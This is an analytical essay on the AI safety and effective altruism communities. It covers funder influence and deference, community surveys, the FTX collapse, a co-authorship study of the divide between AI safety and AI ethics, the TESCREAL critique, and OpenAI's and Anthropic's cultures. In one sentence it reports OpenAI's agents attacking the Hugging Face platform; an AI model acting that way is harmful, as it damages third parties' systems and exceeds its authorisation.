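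This process does not require dishonesty or a threat. Berger warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. Yet Coefficient's current ambitions increase that risk. It wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems, and through *Project Tailwind* it invites founders to take on safety problems that "no one owns". Such a call may well fill real gaps, but applicants also learn from it what the largest funder considers a gap.

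### A hundred opinions that count as three

A little statistics shows how much agreement is worth when people share their mistakes. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people correlate at *r*. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If *m* people made completely independent errors, their average would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent opinions to which the group is equivalent:

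*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With no correlation between their judgements, 100 people count as 100 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting another 900 people like them hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the count for the first 100 people to about 9.2. A community that wants better judgement would therefore gain more from members who think more independently than from ten times as many members.

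The 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure for AI safety researchers. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, and *r* measures shared errors rather than shared opinions. If a hundred mathematicians each check a proof correctly, they all agree but share no errors.

The case for deference is strongest when some members are more accurate than others. Suppose one member has studied the subject for years, and her error variance is a tenth of everyone else's. If the errors of 100 ordinary members are correlated at 0.3, their average has an error variance about three-tenths of a single member's. The expert is therefore more accurate than the average of all 100, and a newcomer can become much more accurate by copying her. If everyone copies her, they all become more accurate, but the group then has only one opinion, and its members are unlikely to notice if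 she is wrong. Some effective altruists try to keep both the accuracy and the range of opinions by stating what they would believe on their own separately from what they believe after listening to others.

Defenders of deference add that a member working on something of little use would do more good by following the consensus, so complaints about too much deference often depend on believing the consensus is wrong. This is a fair point where some people really do know more, but it is weaker for moral philosophy or the long-term future, where it is hard to show that anyone's judgement is much better than a bright student's. One would expect opinions on these subjects to vary widely, so close agreement is somewhat suspicious.

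### What members think other members think

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active effective altruists and 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares respondents' own opinions with their predictions of what the community as a whole believed. AI has advanced a great deal since, so the opinions are now mainly of historical interest, but the errors in the predictions are still relevant to how such a community works.

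Only about a quarter of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that their movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, meaning those that matter most for the distant future, such as preventing human extinction. Respondents had expected more than 40 per cent to agree. They also rated work on AI and other existential risks as less promising than they expected other members to. AE Studio noted that the movement's funding matched these predictions better than it matched members' actual opinions, and suggested that members were mistaking large funders' preferences for the community's.

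The alignment researchers made similar mistakes. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would consider safety research incompatible with making AI more capable. They were very accurate, though, about which research directions their colleagues favoured. Evaluations and attempts to understand the inner workings of models ranked near the top. Evaluations also received most of the recorded grant money that year, but the survey cannot show whether funding influenced researchers' preferences or the reverse.

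The gap between members' own views and their predictions of the consensus suggests that many had kept their own opinion and assumed they were in a minority. If they had simply adopted what they took to be the consensus, the two would match. This is some evidence against the idea that effective altruists believe whatever their leaders believe, but it supports the account of applicants who guess what others want. People who wrongly think everyone else is convinced have a reason to keep quiet, which leads others to make the same mistake.

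In their written answers, researchers described the field as small, insular and too influenced by a few thinkers, and worried that it lacked ways to correct itself. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers and did not report how many people made each complaint. The company also wants more money for neglected approaches like its own, which gives it an interest in finding the field too narrow.

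A researcher on the larger surveys run by Rethink Priorities, a think tank within the movement, challenged the main result of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* in the discussion below it. In those larger surveys, more than 500 staff of effective altruist organisations and 800 people doing direct work ranked AI and biological risks highest, while less involved members leaned more towards global poverty. AE Studio replied that it had asked different questions of a different sample, but conceded that the larger surveys were a better guide to how members would allocate resources.

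In the larger surveys, the most committed members also prioritize AI risk, which makes it harder to claim that funders have imposed it on a reluctant movement. These members may have become convinced by reading and arguing more as they got involved. People who were not convinced may also have been less likely to get jobs in the movement, or to stay. Following the same people for several years would help separate these explanations.

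### The critics and the replies

Carla Zoe Cremer, an Oxford researcher, had warned in 2020 about the movement's preference for "value-aligned" colleagues. She accepted that people who agree work together efficiently. But a movement that tries to do good under deep uncertainty will make mistakes, and she thought a group chosen for agreement would be slower to notice them. She also criticised the movement's reverence for intelligence, which encouraged members to defer to a few people they considered exceptionally clever.

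In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the dominant way of studying human extinction. She wrote afterwards that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including disputes about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Nobody has shown that a funder threatened to do this, but colleagues apparently feared it enough to argue about publication.

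After FTX collapsed, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) argued that a movement needs institutions that restrain people whatever their intentions, because it cannot rely on good intentions to prevent reckless gambles. This argument resembles the reasoning behind Weber's routinization and has the same limitation, since rules depend on the people who apply them.

The most detailed complaint came in January 2023 from about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk. They posted *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words, under the name ConcernedEAs. They argued that "value-aligned" in practice meant loyal to a set of views, including utilitarianism, longtermism and a particular style of estimating probabilities, most of which have no necessary connection with doing good. They said members welcomed shallow criticism, such as a correction to a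 calculation, but people who offered deep criticism of the movement's leaders or basic methods learned to sound deferential and to present their objections as innocent questions.

ConcernedEAs gave particular weight to funding. They believed funders were sincere in promising to support people who disagreed with them. But grantmakers had similar backgrounds and close social ties with leading researchers, so an applicant who offended one might fear that all the others would hear about it. The contributors planned to stay anonymous until they saw costly signals that deep criticism would not harm careers, funding or friendships.

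Defenders replied on several grounds. RobertM (2023), in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, urged members to publish accurate criticism even if they lost funding, because withholding it would do more damage. The advice is admirable but easier to follow for someone with savings, and *Doing EA Better* describes its contributors as mostly living on short-term grants or savings. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger who once wondered whether the movement had vetted its central ideas reports that he found its leaders careful and impressive when he got to know them better. He reached this view after joining Forethought, a research organisation in the same network. Working there gave him much better information than an outsider has, but also new colleagues whose good opinion he presumably values.

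The hardest claim to check is that funders penalise dissent. When a critic's application is rejected, neither the critic nor anyone who hears about it can tell whether the criticism offended someone or the proposal was weak. Funders could help by asking outside reviewers to score a sample of rejected applications without seeing the applicants' names. The review would still miss any proposals that critics didn't write because they expected to be rejected.

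### FTX as a test

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous example of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job to donate the income. He was a student when MacAskill recommended the idea to him. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019, and by 2022 he was a multibillionaire. In November 2022 FTX could not meet its customers' withdrawals because it had let Alameda use their deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

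In the spring of 2018, a group of managers and staff, many of them effective altruists, left Alameda after a dispute over Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct and his handling of risk. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that, long before FTX collapsed, several of them had told leaders of the movement, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. Beckstead later ran the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay. MacAskill has said that he knew nothing of the fraud.

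A more public warning came in 2022, in an entry to a contest for criticism of the movement. Its author, who used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, objected to dependence on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and thought effective altruists had a blind spot about financial conflicts of interest. The entry won no prize. According to *Doing EA Better*, readers heavily downvoted a comment that gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

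These episodes fit the account of narrowing fairly well. The people with the best information told a few leaders privately, while everyone else saw that respected people trusted Bankman-Fried and took this as a good sign. Each new grant and public appearance seemed to justify that trust, although it rested on a few judgements. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the main threat to the fund itself, and doubted that such people could predict risks to humanity.

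But professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture firm, put more than $200 million into FTX and lost all of it. Its partners did not need grants from Bankman-Fried or share his moral philosophy, so insularity isn't needed to explain why people failed to notice the missing deposits. It may still explain why the movement made so little use of what Alameda's former staff knew, which most investors had never heard. That information concerned Bankman-Fried's character and management, and even someone who believed all of it in 2018 could not have deduced the later theft. But it would have given a prudent charity reason to keep him at a distance, and perhaps to ask who controlled the accounts.

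Effective altruists disagreed about whether FTX reflected deeper problems in the movement. In the 2024 survey by AE Studio, their opinions formed an almost perfect bell curve, with the largest group in the middle.

### Boards, conflicts of interest and new money

The most obvious conflict of interest was at Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed many of the movement's main projects. Beckstead sat on both boards while running the Future Fund, and MacAskill was a trustee of the British charity while advising the fund, so both men had responsibilities to the donor and to a recipient. The law firm Mintz investigated for Effective Ventures and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, held its own inquiry and was satisfied with how the trustees had protected the charity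 after the collapse. Neither inquiry was meant to explain how the wider movement had weighed the early warnings, which many members most wanted to know.

Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards, new trustees joined, and the charity decided to turn its projects into separate organisations with their own boards. A small task force collected advice for other organisations on choosing trustees, handling conflicts of interest and protecting whistleblowers, but had no power to enforce it. These changes make it harder for one person to represent both the funder and the recipient of a grant, but they do little to stop researchers from writing what they guess a funder wants to read.

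Ties between funders and AI companies predated FTX. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz became an early investor. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personal profit. The transfer removes their own financial interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

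The head of one animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In AI safety, however, the collapse at first increased reliance on one funder, because it removed the largest alternative to Open Philanthropy. More recently, the sources of money have multiplied. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. Lightcone Commons, which the organisation behind LessWrong launched in 2026, lets several donors share the cost of a project and follow evaluators they trust. It uses a procedure from Tallinn's fund that allows one enthusiastic evaluator to secure money for a project even if the others are unenthusiastic. Its first donors, however, included Tallinn and Moskovitz.

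Much larger sums may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches gifts of shares by its employees, many of whom cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. Only part of this will go to AI safety. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community or effective altruism. Thousands of new donors may therefore bring fewer new opinions than their number suggests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism.

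The donors' fortunes are also correlated. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood, for example, helped to analyse a breach in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and its main supporter expects much of its future growth to come from AI wealth. In October, Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that one colleague put the chance above 10 per cent. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case the old and new funders would run short at the same time. Another colleague was less worried,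 because safety money might matter less if AI stalled. By late November, Anthropic's market value had already fallen from $1.5 trillion at the offering to nearer $1 trillion, which cut the value of its founders' pledge by up to a third before they had given most of it away.

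## The divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Complaints that AI safety research is insular are mostly based on personal experience. Co-authorship data comes closer to a measurement, because published papers record who works with whom. Two computer scientists have used it to estimate how separate AI safety researchers are from those in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies the harm AI systems already do to people. Ethics researchers have shown, for example, that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. Safety researchers worry more about highly capable systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

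The names alone do not explain why AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include ethics research. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

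### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They first kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, this step let through many irrelevant papers, so they also used a language model to check whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers.

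Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, papers with only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent counted as mixed. Authors were classified the same way, based on all their papers. The safety list included "reward hacking" and "existential risk" but also "testing" and "validation", while the ethics list included "racial bias" and "copyright".

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the set, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. Homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same category, was 83.1 per cent. It was 73.5 per cent for ties involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for ties involving an ethics author.

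Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect the two fields. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared in 88.1 per cent of these chains. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results concern authors.

To test whether such patterns could arise by chance, they compared the network with two kinds of randomized network. The first kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of ties but changed whom they were tied to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind. It rose to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, which suggests that these people accounted for much of the contact between the fields.

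### Testing the result

Some homophily would occur even if authors ignored each other's field. If the 2,236 pure authors chose co-authors at random, the chance that a pair would share a category is

(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² ≈ 50.5 per cent.

If ties formed at random, about half would cross between the fields. In the real network only 16.9 per cent do, roughly a third as many. With mixed authors as a third category, random pairing would give about 38 per cent homophily.

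The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because each cross-field tie lowers both fields' figures but enters the total only once. The published percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 cross-field ties. Those 100 are therefore counted in the figures for both safety (277 of 377) and ethics (214 of 314), but only once in the overall figure (491 of 591, or 83.1 per cent).

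This calculation gives exactly the published total using only two categories, although mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left mixed authors out or placed them in whichever field they leaned towards. Leaving them out is hard to reconcile with the stated definitions. Everyone who writes a paper is assigned its keywords, so an author with only safety keywords could never have written with an author who had only ethics keywords, and homophily would be 100 per cent. If mixed authors were placed in the nearer field, many of the ties within each field join people who have worked on both subjects, and the claim that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" would be wrong. Their public code should show which method they used.

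Shared keywords also raise homophily because the same paper counts towards both co-authors' labels, so they tend to get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the comparison.

The concentration of links among a few authors has little to do with safety and ethics. This table shows the share of connecting chains that pass through the top 5 per cent of authors in the real network and in its two randomized versions.

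| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are assigned at random, 86.4 per cent of the chains still pass through the top authors. Most of the concentration arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. In Roytburg and Miller's own figures, the links between the fields decay more slowly in the real network, which loses 37 percentage points, than in the shuffled network, which loses 39, or the rewired one, which loses 59. Yet they call these links extremely fragile and write that they decay much faster than in the randomized networks.

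Distances between authors also suggest a milder divide. A chain of at most five co-authorship steps connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are connected this closely, so an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the gap between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

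A larger doubt is whether the "safety" authors belong to the AI safety community. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compared Roytburg and Miller's labels for 4,317 of the papers with their own classification, which defines safety more narrowly as work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. The two studies agreed about most ethics papers, but only 27.3 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety met the narrower definition. Most of the rest concerned reliability or general machine learning, and many of their authors may have no connection to forums such as LessWrong.

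The study also misses much of the AI safety community, because it excludes preprints and forum posts, where many safety researchers publish first. Of the 2,182 conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety research, only 28 had AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main subject. The 83.1 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of the gap between two kinds of conference research than of the AI safety community's insularity.

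Even that gap may result from ordinary specialization. People who design attacks on language models need different skills from people who interview job applicants about hiring software, and the two groups would probably write few papers together even if they admired each other. Roytburg and Miller did not calculate the same statistic for two subfields with no history of conflict, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, so readers cannot tell from their results whether 83.1 per cent is high.

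### How the fields came apart

Safety and ethics research began with different problems. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom began with the problem of a machine more intelligent than its makers. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of their worries into engineering tasks, such as preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of studies of discrimination by systems already in use, and drew more on law and the social sciences. The two main AI ethics conferences both began in 2018. Safety research still had no conference of its own in 2021, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), but it had workshops, dedicated laboratories and interested philanthropists.

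Each side also argued for giving the other less attention. Ethics researchers argued that speculation about extinction diverts money, talent and public concern from people AI is harming now. Some engineers replied that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. The quarrel became public in 2023. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told an interviewer that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

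Paper counts give the diversion argument little support. Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of papers at ten leading conferences grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. But the number of ethics papers still rose from 318 to 1,213, slightly faster than the conferences grew. It might have risen even faster without competition from safety, and the counts don't measure funding or politicians' attention.

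*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known explanation of what keeps safety researchers together. It describes an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge, and identifies four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Donors often fund several of these activities at once. In the paper's example, an imaginary student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. She chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models, but still reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. People like her carry the community's assumptions into companies, universities and governments.

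*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study by Ahmed and colleagues as showing a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone comes to think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides some evidence against uniformity, since its interviews with 17 safety experts found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, and comparable research on that field is scarce. Ethics researchers have their own conferences, vocabulary and eminent figures, and may be just as close-knit.

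Safety researchers also have practical reasons to stay outside academic channels. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, saying that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even fast conferences take about three months to publish. Hiring a friend of a friend also saves time. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided academic publication because they were too busy, did not know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

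The last reason is the most worrying, because people cannot know which outsiders would have been worth talking to. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, rediscover published methods. But academics helped create the distance. Krueger says most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that the forums offer quicker and more detailed discussion than most academic venues.

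### The TESCREAL critique

The most hostile account of the safety community comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked on the face-analysis study, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an older movement that looked forward to limitless human improvement, and singularitarianism is another that looked forward to superintelligent machines. Cosmism extends such hopes to the colonisation of space.

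Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence and descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They believe these ideologies kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, along with much of their racism and contempt for disabled people. In their account, believers hope for a technological paradise but also fear an apocalypse, since anything powerful enough to create a paradise could also destroy humanity. This fear makes believers want to build the technology first, and talk of "safety" then helps them avoid responsibility for present harm. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

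In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development. Beliefs that lead to opposite conclusions about whether to build AI cannot by themselves explain why companies are building it. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is true or what its present supporters want. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

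Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing attitudes that persist, as well as where those attitudes came from. Silva and Oduro, who accept much of Gebru and Torres's history, offer some relevant data. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their definition, which usually placed papers on social bias in the ethics category. Safety papers may also omit race because of a division of labour, and an abstract is not evidence of what researchers think of anyone. The data are therefore stronger evidence of neglect of the subject than of prejudice.

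### Bubbles and echo chambers in both camps

Most researchers in both fields seem to be in an epistemic bubble, where they hear little from the other side, rather than an echo chamber, where they learn to distrust it. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from each field, including preprints by safety researchers. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They found that 95.4 per cent of the papers did little of either. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

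Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define this "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot establish that it is deliberate. Someone who has found a faster way to inspect a neural network may see no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The scores also depend on judgement. When the two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their ratings at first agreed only loosely with the model's, and agreement improved after they had read its explanations.

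Just 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, 26 of them from ethics. The TESCREAL critique can also discredit safety research for readers who accept it fully, because if they believe safety language exists to evade accountability, they can dismiss a safety researcher's reply as evasion too. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports that the editors of the journal issue containing the critique also suggested that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. This suspicion may be fair, given how much of the research AI companies fund, but it gives readers a reason to discount these publications before reading them. Most ethics researchers do not act on it, since about two-thirds of their papers in Silva and Oduro's collection appeared at mainstream conferences.

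Some safety researchers, too, dismiss ethics researchers as a group, for instance as people who deny what AI can do. More often, safety researchers ignore ethics researchers without distrusting them. Someone who agrees with Tegmark about extinction can believe every finding about biased software and still not read new ones.

Other critics address safety researchers' arguments rather than their motives. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) examine the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and conclude that researchers should pay more attention to how organisations actually use AI. A safety researcher can answer that criticism without first defending their character. But the hostility may be worse than published papers suggest, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection did not include social media or the forums.

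### Questions that fell between the fields

The divide does the most damage when one field's solution causes a problem that the other field studies. Developers train language models to avoid toxic text, which safety researchers usually count as progress. Several studies found that these methods harm speakers of African American English, but they were presented and published as ethics research. Among 254 papers on race, Silva and Oduro found only three that described the harm in safety terms. Company policies have the same divide. Most leading developers' safety frameworks, with exceptions such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination.

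Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify conflicts between safeguards as one of five subjects that need both fields. Another is what tests of AI systems can prove, since researchers on each side have separately noticed that popular tests may not measure what they are meant to. A third is the release of models that anyone can download, where safety researchers fear misuse and ethics researchers fear that a few companies will control access. The fourth is how public authorities could oversee companies racing one another. The last is whether many AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together, which only six of the papers that engaged with both fields took up.

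Fifty-nine papers already did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, which means building a common approach while stating openly where the fields disagree. Many of them applied a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should learn. None of the fifty-nine dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed. So far, the two fields have connected most easily on moral philosophy, while the engineering work remains separate.

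Merging the fields completely would have a drawback, because agreement between two groups that rarely talk is stronger evidence than agreement within either. But that agreement is useful only if somebody reads both groups' work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring such readers together. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second conference in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there and pointed out that the association's own call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

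## OpenAI and Anthropic as communities with a mission

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote his blog post *Successful people* in response to a saying he had heard, that the most successful people create religions and less successful ones create countries or companies. He argued that the most successful founders are trying to build "something closer to a religion" and eventually discover that a company is the easiest way to do it. The journalist Karen Hao used the remark as the epigraph of *Empire of AI*, her 2025 history of OpenAI.

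Altman was making a point about business, since he went on to say that big companies rarely come from founders who change their plans. But OpenAI and Anthropic do recruit people who expect AI to transform the world soon and want some influence over how it happens. They also pay extremely well, which makes it hard to tell how much their staff stay together because of shared beliefs.

### Belief and pay

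The sociologist Carolyn Chen argued in 2022 that work in Silicon Valley had replaced religion as many people's source of community, and that employers borrowed religious practices to make staff more productive. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* recounts her argument and adds that AI companies now have a coherent ideology, which the companies she studied lacked. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI has a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". She has followed some employees for years and says their beliefs changed dramatically after they joined. She attributes the change to spending every day among intelligent, respected colleagues who all talk the same way. The employees may also have responded to evidence, because AI has advanced so much since 2020 that almost anyone watching closely would have raised their expectations.

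Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks to staff at length about AI, politics and war in twice-monthly meetings that employees call his "vision quest". One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in The Information. Other investors complained that he would not listen even to very experienced people in the industry. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, Amodei refused because he thought the stakes were too serious. Employees who joined for the mission may think he kept a promise by refusing, though investors may find it arrogant.

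The financial ties are just as strong. 虎嗅网's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of Anthropic, cites an estimate that the company's stock market listing in November left about 600 employees with shares worth over $100 million each and made more than 5,000 others millionaires. It also reports that only 1 per cent of staff leave voluntarily. Newspapers accused the Unification Church of brainwashing, but most of the people who joined it in Barker's study later left, so by this measure Anthropic retains its members far better.

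The restrictions on share sales will end in spring 2027, which will provide a rough test of why employees stay. If money is the main reason, departures should rise sharply once they can sell. If few leave even then, belief, friendship or interesting work must explain more of their loyalty.

### The split of 2020

In December 2020 Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with six colleagues to found Anthropic. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book that covers the split, and published an article on it in The Atlantic. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, summarises Roose's findings in Chinese.

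The people who left had helped create the beliefs they took with them. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale, an idea that steered OpenAI towards large language models. The same year, according to five of Roose's sources, two of OpenAI's leaders proposed raising money by auctioning rights to its future artificial general intelligence to governments. Amodei objected by email that this would intensify an arms race and undermine the company's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

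OpenAI's charter promised that if another project seemed likely to build artificial general intelligence more safely, OpenAI would stop competing and assist it. Amodei fought to protect this clause when OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to Wallis, a schism is easier when the group leaving has an independent source of legitimacy. The charter gave Amodei's group one, because they could use it to present a new company as more faithful to OpenAI's purpose than OpenAI was.

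They also prepared as any executives would before leaving to start a competitor, discussing in a private chat channel which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, reports that they called the negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many staff could leave with Amodei, how long each would refrain from poaching the other's staff, who could keep research materials, and whether they could criticise each other publicly.

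Amodei has since said that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust (Business Today, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima lists safety as one reason for the split, along with disputes over power and credit. These motives are hard to separate, because people who believe a technology could endanger everyone have a principled reason to care who controls it.

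The split created the competition that both sides had said they feared. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived later without the rivalry. The split also gave dissatisfied staff somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. He kept his profession and much of his social world, so he gave up less than he would have by leaving the industry.

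### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its nonprofit board still controlled the company. The directors' duty was to humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and by the following week more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Five days after removing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

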